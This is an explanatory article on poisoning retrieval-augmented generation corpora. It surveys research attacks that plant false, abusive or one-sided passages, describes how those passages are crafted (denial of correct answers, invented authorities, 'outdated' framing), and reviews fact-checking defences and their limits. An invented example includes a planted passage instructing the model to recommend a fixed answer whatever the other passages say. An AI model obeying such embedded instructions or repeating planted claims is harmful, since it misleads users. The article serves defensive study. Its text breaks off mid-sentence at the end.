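# Detecting Poisoned Retrieval Corpora: False or Toxic Content and Truthful but Biased Passages

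## How retrieval works and what a poisoned passage is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program answers a question by looking up passages in a collection of documents, the corpus, and passing them with the question to a language model, which writes the answer. AI summaries in search engines and many customer-support assistants work this way. RAG gives a model recent or specialised information without retraining, but it also makes the answers depend on the corpus, so anyone who can add a document has some chance of changing what users read. Researchers call this corpus poisoning. A poisoned passage is one that somebody placed in the corpus to change the system's answers. Every other passage is benign, even if it is wrong or badly written.

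### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator collects documents and cuts them into chunks, because a whole manual or web page is often too long to give to the language model. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, used chunks of 512 or 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They overlapped neighbouring chunks by 64 or 100 tokens so that a statement at a boundary appears whole in at least one chunk. A neural network called an encoder then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of usually hundreds of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The system stores the embeddings in an index.

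When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding as well, and the retriever compares it with those in the index. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *d*, with E standing for the embedding, Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, write it as

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom treats each list as an arrow in space and multiplies the arrows' lengths, so that after the division only their directions affect the score. The result is 1 for two arrows that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers and the question's embedding were (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and a passage at (5, 0) would score 15/25,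 or 0.6. The retriever would rank the first passage higher. The formula includes no measure of whether a passage is true, who wrote it or what it leaves out.

Other retrievers include BM25, an older method that scores passages by the words they share with the question, and graph-based retrievers, which follow links between related documents. Whichever method it uses, the retriever passes on only the few highest-scoring passages, called the top *k*. Wu and Saxena set *k* to 5, as did Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) in *PoisonedRAG*. The smallest corpus in *PoisonedRAG* held 2,681,468 texts, so a planted passage had to rank among the top five of about 2.7 million to be retrieved.

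The system then inserts the selected passages into a prompt. The sample prompt that Wu and Saxena give opens with a request to answer accurately and objectively from the context, lists the passages by number, and ends with the question. It gives no author, date or source for any passage. The generator, a language model, then writes the answer from the prompt.

### The two conditions

A planted passage therefore works only if the retriever selects it and it changes the generator's answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They test the second by giving a model the passage on its own and checking whether the model gives the attacker's answer.

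In their comparisons, neither condition achieved much without the other. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. On a set of questions with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia, planted texts that only repeated the question took all of the top five places, but the success rate was 3%. Text optimised only to force the wanted answer never reached the top five, and the rate was 2%. Passages built to meet both conditions succeeded on 97% of the targeted questions.

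The same split appears in a more realistic setting. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many web searches and write a report from the results. In a simulation that left the live web unchanged, they added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search snippet of one web page. The open-source agent Co-STORM retrieved the altered snippet in 60.6% of runs, and 30.7% of all reports named the invented entity. No report named it unless the agent had retrieved the snippet, so about half of the runs that retrieved it produced a report naming the entity. From the 30.7% alone, a defender cannot tell whether to work on the search or on the model.

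Routine engineering settings affect how likely a poisoned passage is to be retrieved. Pereira and colleagues tested 432 combinations of these settings and found that raising *k* from 2 to 5 increased that likelihood by about nine percentage points. Graph-based retrieval lowered it by about 17 points compared with BM25. Part of that gap is probably due to their attack, which began each planted text with the question itself and so favored a retriever that counts shared words, as BM25 does.

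The generation condition is looser for questions of opinion, since there may be no single wrong answer to aim for. The answer only has to lean further towards the attacker's side than it would have without the poisoned passage.

### Who can add a passage, and what they know

The simplest way to get a poisoned passage into a retrieval corpus is to publish a web page. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) describes how Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes on an entirely invented article for his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. This was an easy case because hardly anyone else had written about the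 subject. A Business Insider reporter later tried to take the title with her own article and failed. Germain guesses that other pages, including his piece for the BBC, had by then repeated his claim and raised it in the search results.

An attacker can avoid that contest by editing a page that already ranks well. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, which its makers considered conservative. Posting a Reddit comment requires even less access. Across 176 questions, Zhang and colleagues found that pages anyone can write to, such as Reddit threads, YouTube videos and Wikipedia articles, made up between 16.7% and 23.4% of the URLs that three open-source research agents retrieved. They chose topics where such pages are common, so the share for questions in general may well be lower. Among commercial products, such pages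 made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent.

Attackers can also insert passages into private collections. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties as possible routes, and Zou and colleagues add insiders who upload files. Most success rates in this literature are measured for an attacker who already has write access. Zhang and colleagues consider that assumption often unrealistic for curated or proprietary stores, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) declares the question of how often attackers can gain access outside its scope.

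Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more widely:

- The attacker in *Confundo* (2026) knows nothing about the system's components and cannot put questions to it. All they can do is prepare documents that the system will later collect.
- In *ToxicRAG* the attacker knows the target question and the answer they want, adds one document per question, and has no information about the retriever or the generator.
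- *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) allows six exploratory questions through the public chat interface, one added document, and one more question to observe the result.
- Zou and colleagues also test an attacker who has the retriever's parameters. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because some products ship with a retriever that anyone can download.
- *Joint-GCG* (2025) goes furthest, with full access to the parameters of both retriever and generator, or to a substitute model that the attacker runs at home.

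Nearly all these attackers choose their questions beforehand. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 works in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Of the 64 attack papers, 31 target more than a fixed list of known questions or records, such as any question users may later ask about a topic. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such attacks, and both protect confidential data, which does not help against altered answers. The survey also found that few defences had been tested against an attacker who knows about them. A detection figure from a test without such an attacker is best read as an upper limit.

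### An invented example: the main street

The town and figures in this example are invented. A year ago, the town closed its main street to cars as a trial. Residents now ask the town's RAG assistant whether the street should stay closed. Five facts are true in the example.

- The number of people walking on the street rose from 4,000 to 5,200 a day.
- Traffic injuries on the street fell from 14 in the year before the closure to 5 in the year after it.
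- Nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from exhaust fumes, fell from 38 to 27 micrograms per cubic metre.
- The combined takings of the street's 60 shops fell by 6%.
- Traffic on the parallel street rose from 5,000 to 6,100 vehicles a day.

The figures for walkers, injuries and pollution favour keeping the closure, while the takings and the parallel street count against it. An opponent of the closure then plants four passages. All four are plainly about the main street, so the retriever is likely to score them highly.

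- The false passage reports that 25 of the 60 shops have shut for good since the closure. None has.
- The abusive passage heaps insults on the people who support the closure. It contains no figure and no claim that anyone could check.
- The instruction passage starts with ordinary sentences about the street and then addresses the language model, directing it to recommend reopening whatever the other passages contain.
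- The one-sided passage reads: "Since the closure, the takings of the street's 60 shops have fallen by 6%, and traffic on the parallel street has risen from 5,000 to 6,100 vehicles a day."

Both statements in the one-sided passage are true, but the passage is biased in which true facts it reports. A shopkeeper might post the same sentence in good faith, in which case it would be benign.

Researchers treat these as separate problems. *RAGuard* (2026), a defence against fabricated facts, excludes embedded instructions and opinion manipulation from its scope. Its detector checks how stable the model's answers are, which is uninformative when a question has several defensible answers. Wu and Saxena likewise say that their defence against one-sided passages is not a general remedy for poisoning.

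### What counts as detection

Three numbers describe a detector. The detection rate is the share of poisoned passages that it flags. A false positive is a benign passage that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign passages that meet this fate. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are poisoned. (Zou and colleagues use "precision" for something else, the share of retrieved texts that are malicious, which measures the attack and not a defence.)

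A detector's precision depends heavily on how rare poisoned passages are. For example, a hypothetical detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate might be used to find 50 poisoned passages, five for each of ten targeted questions. It could scan either the whole of the smallest corpus that Zou and colleagues used, or only the five passages retrieved for each of 10,000 user questions, including the ten targeted ones.

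| | Whole corpus | Retrieved passages only |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages | 50 | 50 |
| Benign passages | 2,681,468 | 49,950 |
| Poisoned passages flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Benign passages flagged | about 26,800 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 0.2% | about 8% |

A moderator who reviewed every passage flagged in the whole corpus would read nearly 600 passages for each poisoned one. Both columns use the same detector, yet its precision would be about 99% on a test set that is half poison. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the passages is poisoned.

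Some defences flag individual passages, while others judge the retrieved passages together and flag the set. Flagging a single passage makes sense for the false passage about the shops, because the fault is in the text. If all five passages dwell on lost takings and diverted traffic, the set is one-sided even though each passage is accurate. A defence can warn about the set without identifying which of the five, if any, an attacker wrote.

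A system can also limit the harm without flagging any passages. Xu and colleagues describe RobustRAG, a defence that processes each passage in isolation and combines the results, so that one bad passage has a bounded effect. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) restricts how retrieved documents can interact inside the generator. Such methods have no detection rate or precision, so the tests are whether they lower the attack success rate and keep answers to ordinary questions as good as before. Combining results also assumes that most of the retrieved passages are benign, but in the main experiments of Zou and colleagues, nearly all of the five retrieved passages were planted.

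## How attacks with false content are tested

Most studies of poisoning with false passages use the same experimental design. The researchers collect factual questions with known answers and choose a wrong answer for each. They plant a few passages that support the wrong answer, put the questions to the system and count how often it gives the answer they chose. Zou and colleagues set this pattern in 2024 with their attack, PoisonedRAG. Later papers have largely kept its question sets and changed what the attacker is allowed to do.

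### The PoisonedRAG experiment

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three public collections: Natural Questions, which has about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia; HotpotQA, which has about 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia; and MS-MARCO, which has about 8.8 million from web pages. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document. Every question had a short factual answer, such as the release date of a phone. GPT-4 made up a wrong answer to each, and the researchers checked by hand that it differed from the right one. Before the attack, the system correctly answered 70% of the questions from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO.

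Each planted text has one part to meet the generation condition and one to meet the retrieval condition. GPT-4 wrote the first part, which states the false claim in about 30 words. When a version failed the researchers' test of the generation condition, GPT-4 wrote a new one. It needed fewer than three attempts on average.

The second part gets the text retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can put the question in front of the claim, since the question is most similar to itself. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can also swap words to move the text's embedding even closer to the question's. Swapping words made little difference to the success rate, and it left garbled phrases at the start of the text that a detector can look for.

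With five planted texts per question and Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the attack succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions items, 99% of those from HotpotQA and 91% of those from MS-MARCO. Five texts among millions sounds like very little poison, but for Natural Questions they took 96% of the places in the top five. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five were planted, with these results on Natural Questions:

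| Planted texts among the five retrieved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

A single false text next to four ordinary ones was therefore enough for nearly half of the questions.

The attack usually works even when the user's wording differs from what the attacker expected. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, the success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. An agent that searched and reasoned in several steps was harder to mislead, with success rates between 52% and 72%. The attack had almost no effect on questions that the attacker had not chosen. When Zou and colleagues tried 1,000 such questions, the retriever returned a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An operator who monitors accuracy on ordinary questions would therefore probably not notice the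 attack.

A program scores each answer by checking whether it contains the attacker's wrong answer as a string of characters. This can overcount or undercount successes. In one case, a text that GPT-4 wrote for the attack set its false claim about the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe. The generator repeated this, then named the real composer, and the program counted a success. In another case, the program missed a success because the attacker's answer was "2" and the generator wrote "two". When the researchers scored the Natural Questions answers by hand, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2.

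### One passage instead of five

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that planting five texts for every question takes substantial resources and is easy to notice. For most of the 50 Natural Questions items they examined, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer, so five planted texts would easily outnumber them.

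Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question. The text mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as outdated and presents the wrong answer as the latest information. This exploits one of the main reasons for using RAG, its access to recent information. One version of CorruptRAG fills in a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose. The attacker has to know the correct answer, which is usually easy to find for factual questions.

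Zhang, Chen and colleagues also limited PoisonedRAG to one planted text. Its success rate was then 52% to 83%, compared with 84% to 98% for CorruptRAG. On Natural Questions, the retriever found the planted text for 98% or 99% of the questions with both attacks, so CorruptRAG's advantage there must come from its effect on the generator.

*DenialRAG* (2026) also supplies a reason for the supposed error. Its passages, of at most 100 words, name the correct answer and explain why earlier sources supposedly gave it by mistake. In one example from the paper, a passage gives a false episode count for a television season and explains that older lists had counted a two-part finale as one episode. The researchers removed one element at a time to find out what made the passages work. Removing the denial lowered the success rate by an average of 17 percentage points. Reducing the explanation to one sentence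 of denial lowered it by only about three points on two of the three datasets. The same paper tests AuthChain, an earlier attack that attributes the wrong answer to invented experts or institutions.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) combines these devices. Its document states the accepted answer, describes invented events that have supposedly overturned it, and lists authorities (15 by default) that supposedly endorse the new one. The "toxic" in the name means poisonous. The attack promotes false answers to factual questions in documents written like sober reference articles, so a classifier for abusive language would find nothing to flag.

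The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across generators and datasets when no defence is used. The PoisonedRAG row is for an attacker without access to the retriever.

| Attack | Planted texts per question | How the text supports the wrong answer | Generators | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | States it as fact | PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and five Llama 2 and Vicuna models | 88–99% |
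| CorruptRAG | 1 | Calls the correct answer outdated | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 84–98% |
| AuthChain, as tested in *DenialRAG* | 1 | Cites invented authorities | Eight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 | 29–87% |
| DenialRAG | 1 | Explains the correct answer away | The same eight models | 31–94% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | Invents events and endorsements | Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 61–91% |

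The last column does not reliably rank the attacks, because the same attack can score differently in different papers. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG reached 95% on Natural Questions against GPT-4o mini in its own paper, but 79% on the same model and dataset in *DenialRAG*. Both tests used one planted text and five retrieved passages. *DenialRAG* kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, which probably makes the attacker's task harder and may explain part of the gap. Still, the 16-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over its strongest rival in any of its comparisons, which ranged from 0 to 11 points.

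The choice of generator matters at least as much. All five one-passage attacks in *DenialRAG* succeeded more often against GPT-5.2 than against the older GPT-4o, on every dataset. GPT-5.5 resisted DenialRAG's own passages fairly well, with attack success rates of 44%, 44% and 31% on the three datasets. But it gave the wrong answer on 76%, 91% and 69% of questions when attacked with the rewritten CorruptRAG passages, so testing it with DenialRAG's passages alone would have made it seem much safer than it is.

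The ToxicRAG figures need the most caution. For Natural Questions, the researchers used only the 115 to 127 clean passages linked to the 100 sampled questions, instead of the full 2.7 million. They added 100 planted documents, so about 45% of the collection was poison. The paper warns against reading the results as measurements on full corpora. DeepSeek's chat model both wrote the planted documents and judged whether the attack had succeeded. The samples are also small for the paper's comparisons. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, ToxicRAG scored 88% and AuthChain 83%, but with 100 questions per attack, the sampling error on that difference is about ten points either way.

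### Thirteen attacks under one set of rules

Comparisons between attacks are more reliable when one team runs them all. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Seven of the attacks try to make the system give a chosen wrong answer, three try to make it refuse a particular question, and three try to make it refuse any question that contains a chosen trigger phrase. In the main tests, GPT-4o mini wrote the answers from five retrieved passages. The retrieval scores imply that five texts were planted per question, even for CorruptRAG, which was designed to need only one.

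Several attacks did worse than in their original papers. Without access to the retriever, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions items, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 97% with PaLM 2. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute the gap to the different generator, but PaLM 2 is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly. Phantom, a trigger attack, never succeeded on Natural Questions, although the team says it reproduced the method faithfully.

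They then made a medium and a large expansion of each corpus by adding texts that contain the correct answer and closely match the question. The table shows the results on Natural Questions. "Share of places" is the average proportion of planted passages among the five retrieved.

| | Standard corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, success rate | 62% | 11% | 3% |
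| PoisonedRAG, share of places | 96% | 48% | 19% |
| CorruptRAG (rewritten), success rate | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG (rewritten), share of places | 95% | 40% | 17% |

The planted texts lost places in the top five, but that explains only part of the drop. In the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG's texts still held about half of the places, yet the attack succeeded on only 11% of the questions. Zou and colleagues had measured 76% success with two planted texts out of five. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the generators were different, but the other retrieved passages also differed. For most questions, the standard corpus supplies only one correct text among the top five, and the rest are mostly irrelevant. In the expanded corpus, the planted texts compete with several passages that give the right answer.

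CorruptRAG's rewritten texts remained more effective than PoisonedRAG's, even though they took slightly fewer places. The template version's success rate fell from 89% to 14% and then to zero, mainly because the retriever stopped returning it. The benchmark's introduction describes the template version as more resilient, but its results table shows that the rewritten version was. In the original CorruptRAG paper, adding correct material had reduced the rewritten version's success rate only from 95% to 81%. The attack's success evidently depends heavily on how much correct material is added and whether it displaces the planted text.

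The usual laboratory figures therefore come from tests that favour the attacker, because the corpus has perhaps one good passage on the question and often five planted ones. Some real collections are similar. A company wiki, for example, may have a single page about an expense rule, so a false page would have little competition. Coverage of a widely reported event is closer to the expanded corpora, though those favour the defender because the researchers added correct texts for the questions under attack.

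Searching a second copy of the document collection can also help limit an attack. Pereira and colleagues found that adding an unpoisoned copy pushed the poisoned passage down the ranking by about 1.7 places on average. When they poisoned the second copy too, the passage moved back up nearly as far.

Defence results also depend on how many texts the attacker plants, so a test with five per question does not show that a defence works against one. In the benchmark, which planted five, two filters that try to detect poisoned texts left PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions almost unchanged, at 60% and 61%. TrustRAG, a combined defence that groups similar passages and checks them against the model's own knowledge, cut it to 5%. It also cut the success rate of the rewritten version of CorruptRAG from 88% to 4%. *DenialRAG* tested TrustRAG against the same version of CorruptRAG, with the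 same dataset and generator but only one planted text per question, and success fell only from 79% to 66%. This is probably because five texts pushing the same claim form a group that is easier to spot than a single text.

### A falsehood on the open web

Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog ranking shows that a planted falsehood can reach the users of deployed assistants. It gives no success rate, because there is no set of similar attempts to count. It resembles the laboratory setting that is easiest for the attacker, a corpus with almost no competing text. If Germain is right about why the Business Insider reporter failed to displace him, his falsehood already had the advantage that correct texts have in an expanded corpus when the reporter tried.

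In a laboratory, researchers can remove the planted text, ask the question again and attribute any change in the answer to that text. They can also see which passages the generator received. Outsiders who test a commercial assistant usually cannot do either, so they may show that a falsehood reaches users without learning how it got there. If the assistant repeats a false claim, the source may be the planted page, another page that copied it, or something the model learned in training. If the assistant gives the right answer, it may have rejected the page or never retrieved it.

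### Questions without a single correct answer

Zou and colleagues chose questions with specific factual answers because such answers can be scored. Nearly every step of the design relies on knowing the correct answer. Researchers need it to choose a wrong answer, to confirm that the system worked before the attack, and to enlarge a corpus with correct texts. For CorruptRAG and DenialRAG, they also need it to write the poisoned passage.

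The invented town's question, whether the main street should stay closed to cars, has no such answer. Suppose the assistant used to mention all five facts and recommend keeping the closure. After someone plants the one-sided passage, it still mentions all five, but it opens with the shops' lost takings and calls the case for the closure uncertain. This helps the attacker, but a program that searches for the 6% fall in takings would find it in both answers, and one that searches for a recommendation to reopen the street would find it in neither. To measure the change, a researcher would have to compare the two answers and judge how far the second leans towards the opponents of the closure.

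## What fact-checking catches and what it misses

An automated fact-checker compares the statements in a passage with evidence from other sources. An operator can run one when a document enters the corpus, or later, on the few passages the retriever selects. Fact-checking is the obvious defence against false-content poisoning, and it can work well when good evidence is available. It helps much less against one-sided poisoning, because the statements in those passages are true.

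### From a passage to a verdict

Most fact-checkers work in four steps. First, the checker splits the passage into claims, which are statements short enough to check one at a time. It then searches a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or a news archive, for evidence about each claim. Next, a language model compares each claim with the evidence and labels it as supported, refuted or not settled. Finally, the checker combines the labels into a verdict on the whole passage, for example by flagging any passage that contains a refuted claim.

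*WikiCheck* (Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper, 2021) describes a free tool that checks one claim at a time. It searches Wikipedia for related articles, compares the claim with sentences in them and labels the claim. This takes about six seconds per claim without a graphics card. Newer checkers rely more on large language models. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, InFact and DEFAME. InFact splits a claim into smaller questions, looks for evidence on each and combines the answers. DEFAME searches in rounds and adjusts each search based on earlier results.

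The table shows how each of the four steps applies to two of the invented main-street passages, assuming the town publishes a business register, sales figures and traffic counts.

| Step | False passage | One-sided passage |
|---|---|---|
| Split into claims | 25 of the 60 shops have shut for good since the closure | Takings have fallen by 6%; traffic on the parallel street has risen from 5,000 to 6,100 vehicles a day |
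| Find evidence | The register lists all 60 shops as open | The sales figures and traffic counts give the same numbers |
| Label each claim | Refuted | Both supported |
| Combine the labels | Flagged | Passed |

The fact-checker works correctly in both columns. A better one would still pass the one-sided passage, with more confidence in its two claims, and would still pass the abusive passage because it contains no claim to check.

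### How accurate current checkers are

Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from PolitiFact, an American organisation whose journalists rate political statements on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". The ratings cover omissions as well as falsehoods. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) defines a true statement as one that is accurate and leaves out nothing significant, and a half-true statement as one that is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context.

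DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to assign these ratings to more than 6,000 claims. They scored the models with macro F1. For each rating, F1 combines precision *P* (the share of claims given that rating that deserve it) with recall *R* (the share of claims deserving the rating that receive it):

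$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the average F1 score across the six ratings. A perfect checker scores 1, and one that guesses at random among six equally common ratings scores about 0.17. Without any documents, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and models trained to reason at length did little better. Web search improved scores moderately, even though PolitiFact's own articles are on the web. When DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database, the best model reached 0.90.

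The database held PolitiFact's article on each tested claim, and every summary ended with the verdict. The score of 0.90 therefore measures how well a model can find and use a verdict that a journalist has already reached. An operator facing a new falsehood has no such article. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better without these articles.

A checker also has to avoid flagging true statements. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used a GPT model to score how misleading social media posts were, and compared its scores on 2,159 claims with PolitiFact's verdicts. The model correctly classified 92% of the false or mostly false claims, but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones. If few passages in a corpus are false, a checker with those rates would flag far more true passages than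 false ones. Ordinary passages are probably easier to judge, because PolitiFact picks statements that somebody has reason to doubt. Even claims that PolitiFact rated fully true, with nothing significant missing, had an average misleadingness score of 0.66, compared with 0.92 for false ones, so statements that are true but misleading probably don't account for all the high scores.

### Why false passages get through

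A checker needs evidence to refute a claim. Wikipedia is unlikely to record how many shops are open on one street, so WikiCheck would probably return "not enough info" for the false main-street passage. If the operator lets such unsettled claims through, falsehoods on obscure subjects will get into the corpus. Blocking them would also remove accurate passages that no other source confirms, such as the only page about an expense rule in a company wiki.

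Sometimes the evidence exists but the search misses it. When Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper sent unedited claims to Wikipedia's search engine and asked for ten results, it returned an average of 63% of the articles it should have found. Searching separately for each name in the claim raised this to 88%, with fewer results to read.

Evidence also goes out of date. If three shops on the main street really do close next month, a checker that relies on last year's register will refute an accurate report. CorruptRAG's trick of calling the correct answer outdated is therefore harder to counter, because real and invented updates both contradict an old reference. Reference collections can also change quickly. Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper tested their tool in 2021 on a dataset built from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, and 11.5% of the articles the live search returned had no matching text in the old copy.

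Splitting a passage into claims can also introduce errors. Suppose a passage discusses the parallel street and then continues, "Traffic has risen from 5,000 to 6,100 vehicles a day." Taken alone, the sentence does not name a street. A checker might compare it with figures for the main street, which has no cars, and label it refuted.

### When the evidence is poisoned

A fact-checker that retrieves evidence is a RAG system, so an attacker can poison it. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that reverse a checker's verdict, so that the checker supports a false claim or refutes a true one. Their attack, also called ADMIT, drafts a passage arguing against the correct verdict and tests it on a stand-in checker with stand-in evidence. If the verdict does not change, a language model revises the passage. The attacker needs no access to the real checker's model or retriever.

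The study used 100 claims from each of four datasets, on general knowledge, science, climate and health. Before the attack, the checker had labeled half of the claims true and half false. The team planted between one and five passages per claim and tested 11 language models as checkers. An attack counted as a success only if it fully reversed the verdict, so a switch to "not enough info" didn't count. The average success rate was 86%, although fewer than one in a million texts in the collection were planted.

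The results with ten retrieved passages are more informative, because at least half of those passages were genuine. With GPT-4o as the checker, one planted passage reversed 21% to 48% of the verdicts, depending on the dataset, and five reversed 59% to 82%. The genuine passages therefore helped, but not enough to make the verdicts reliable.

One remedy had the checker reach a separate verdict from each passage and take a majority vote, but this often increased the attack's success. Grouping similar passages and giving each group a confidence score worked better. Wu and colleagues also tested an agent that searched repeatedly and reworded its searches. The attack succeeded against it in 37% to 65% of cases with the fewest planted passages and in 88% to 94% with the most. All these checkers judged only the text. The team notes that real fact-checking systems also use a source's publisher and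 date, which might expose some planted passages.

Fact2Fiction (He et al.) attacks InFact and DEFAME, the two checkers that break claims into parts. It predicts which smaller questions the checker will generate and plants false evidence for each. The attacker first submits the claim, uses the explanation published with the verdict to find which evidence decided it, and aims the planted texts at that evidence.

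The claims came from a collection compiled from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. For each checker, He and colleagues kept only the claims it had correctly labelled as supported or refuted, which left 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. Each claim had its own store of evidence, averaging about 823 items. The table shows how often the attacks reversed a verdict. The "Simple" checker searches for the whole claim without breaking it up.

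| Checker | PoisonedRAG, 1% planted | Fact2Fiction, 1% planted | PoisonedRAG, 8% planted | Fact2Fiction, 8% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 42% | 43% | 57% | 66% |
| DEFAME | 34% | 42% | 42% | 64% |
| InFact | 36% | 46% | 45% | 60% |

Splitting the claim into parts gave real protection against PoisonedRAG, whose texts address only the whole claim, but Fact2Fiction removed most of that advantage. Part of its success came from using the fact-checker's explanations. With 1% planted, its success rate against DEFAME fell from 42% to 35% when the attacker spread the planted texts evenly instead of concentrating them on the points that mattered in the explanation. Operators could hide the explanations, but then users couldn't judge a verdict for themselves.

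In tests by He et al., a filter that removes tightly clustered evidence cut the Fact2Fiction attack's success rate from 42% to 26% on DEFAME and from 46% to 27% on InFact. These results are a little more encouraging than their conclusion that existing defences are ineffective.

For defending a RAG corpus, the choice of reference collection matters at least as much as the choice of checker. If the checker looks for evidence in the same corpus, an attacker who can plant a falsehood can also plant evidence for it. A separate collection with controlled access is safer. Pereira and colleagues' second copy of the documents likewise helped only while it stayed unpoisoned.

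### Misleading evidence that nobody planted

A fact-checker can make mistakes even without an attacker. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to measure this, called RAGuard but unrelated to the defence of the same name. The benchmark contains 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates, with roughly equal numbers of them true and false according to PolitiFact, and 16,331 Reddit posts on the same subjects. Some of the posts are misleading, but none were planted by an attacker.

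To label the posts, the team gave GPT-4 a claim with one post and asked for a verdict on the claim. They labelled the post supporting if the verdict was right, misleading if it was wrong, and unrelated if GPT-4 found the post irrelevant. They labelled 1,812 posts misleading, 11% of the total. Zeng and colleagues describe such posts as distorting facts through framing, omission or biased presentation. But the procedure tests only a post's effect on the model, so a plainly false post could get the same label as a truthful but selective one.

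They then tested eight models, six of which appear in the table. A model that guessed would be right about half the time.

| Model | No documents | Five retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 63.1% | 33.4% |
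| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 61.4% | 36.8% |

The last column overstates the danger, because its posts were selected for having misled a model. The column for five retrieved posts is closer to normal use. There, every model did worse than it did without posts, by anywhere from half a percentage point to 12 points. For 45% of the claims, at least one of the five posts was misleading.

Zeng and colleagues give one example in which a model treated a writer's opinion as fact, and another in which it rejected a true claim because the post described a different year. People may handle such posts better, but the test included only four people and 64 claims, too few to be conclusive. Two volunteers with little political knowledge became more accurate when they could read the posts, and two experts did about as well with the posts as without them.

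The team also tried Corrective RAG, which grades retrieved documents for relevance and searches the web when the grades are low. Llama 2 scored 50.6% without documents and 37.2% with Corrective RAG applied to the benchmark's posts. Grading for relevance is poorly suited to this problem because a misleading post about a claim can still be relevant to it.

### WikiCheck and one-sided passages

Wu and Saxena ran the most direct test of fact-checking against one-sided poisoning. They told a language model to write factually correct passages that each favoured one side of a question, some for one side and some for the other, and planted them in the corpus. The fact-checker, WikiCheck, accepts only single claims, so they split the planted and benign passages into sentences and submitted each sentence separately.

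| | Benign passages | Planted, one side | Planted, other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled "not enough info" | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Supported, among the remaining sentences | 63% | 73% | 79% |
| Refuted, among the remaining sentences | 37% | 27% | 21% |

WikiCheck could not distinguish the planted passages from the benign ones. The share of sentences it could neither support nor refute was almost the same in all three groups, and it labeled the rest as supported more often in planted passages than in benign ones. A filter that removed the passages with the most refuted sentences would tend to remove benign passages first.

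A rule that flags any passage with a refuted sentence would do no better. If a checker refutes a share *r* of sentences, and its labels are independent of each other, the chance that it refutes at least one of *n* sentences is

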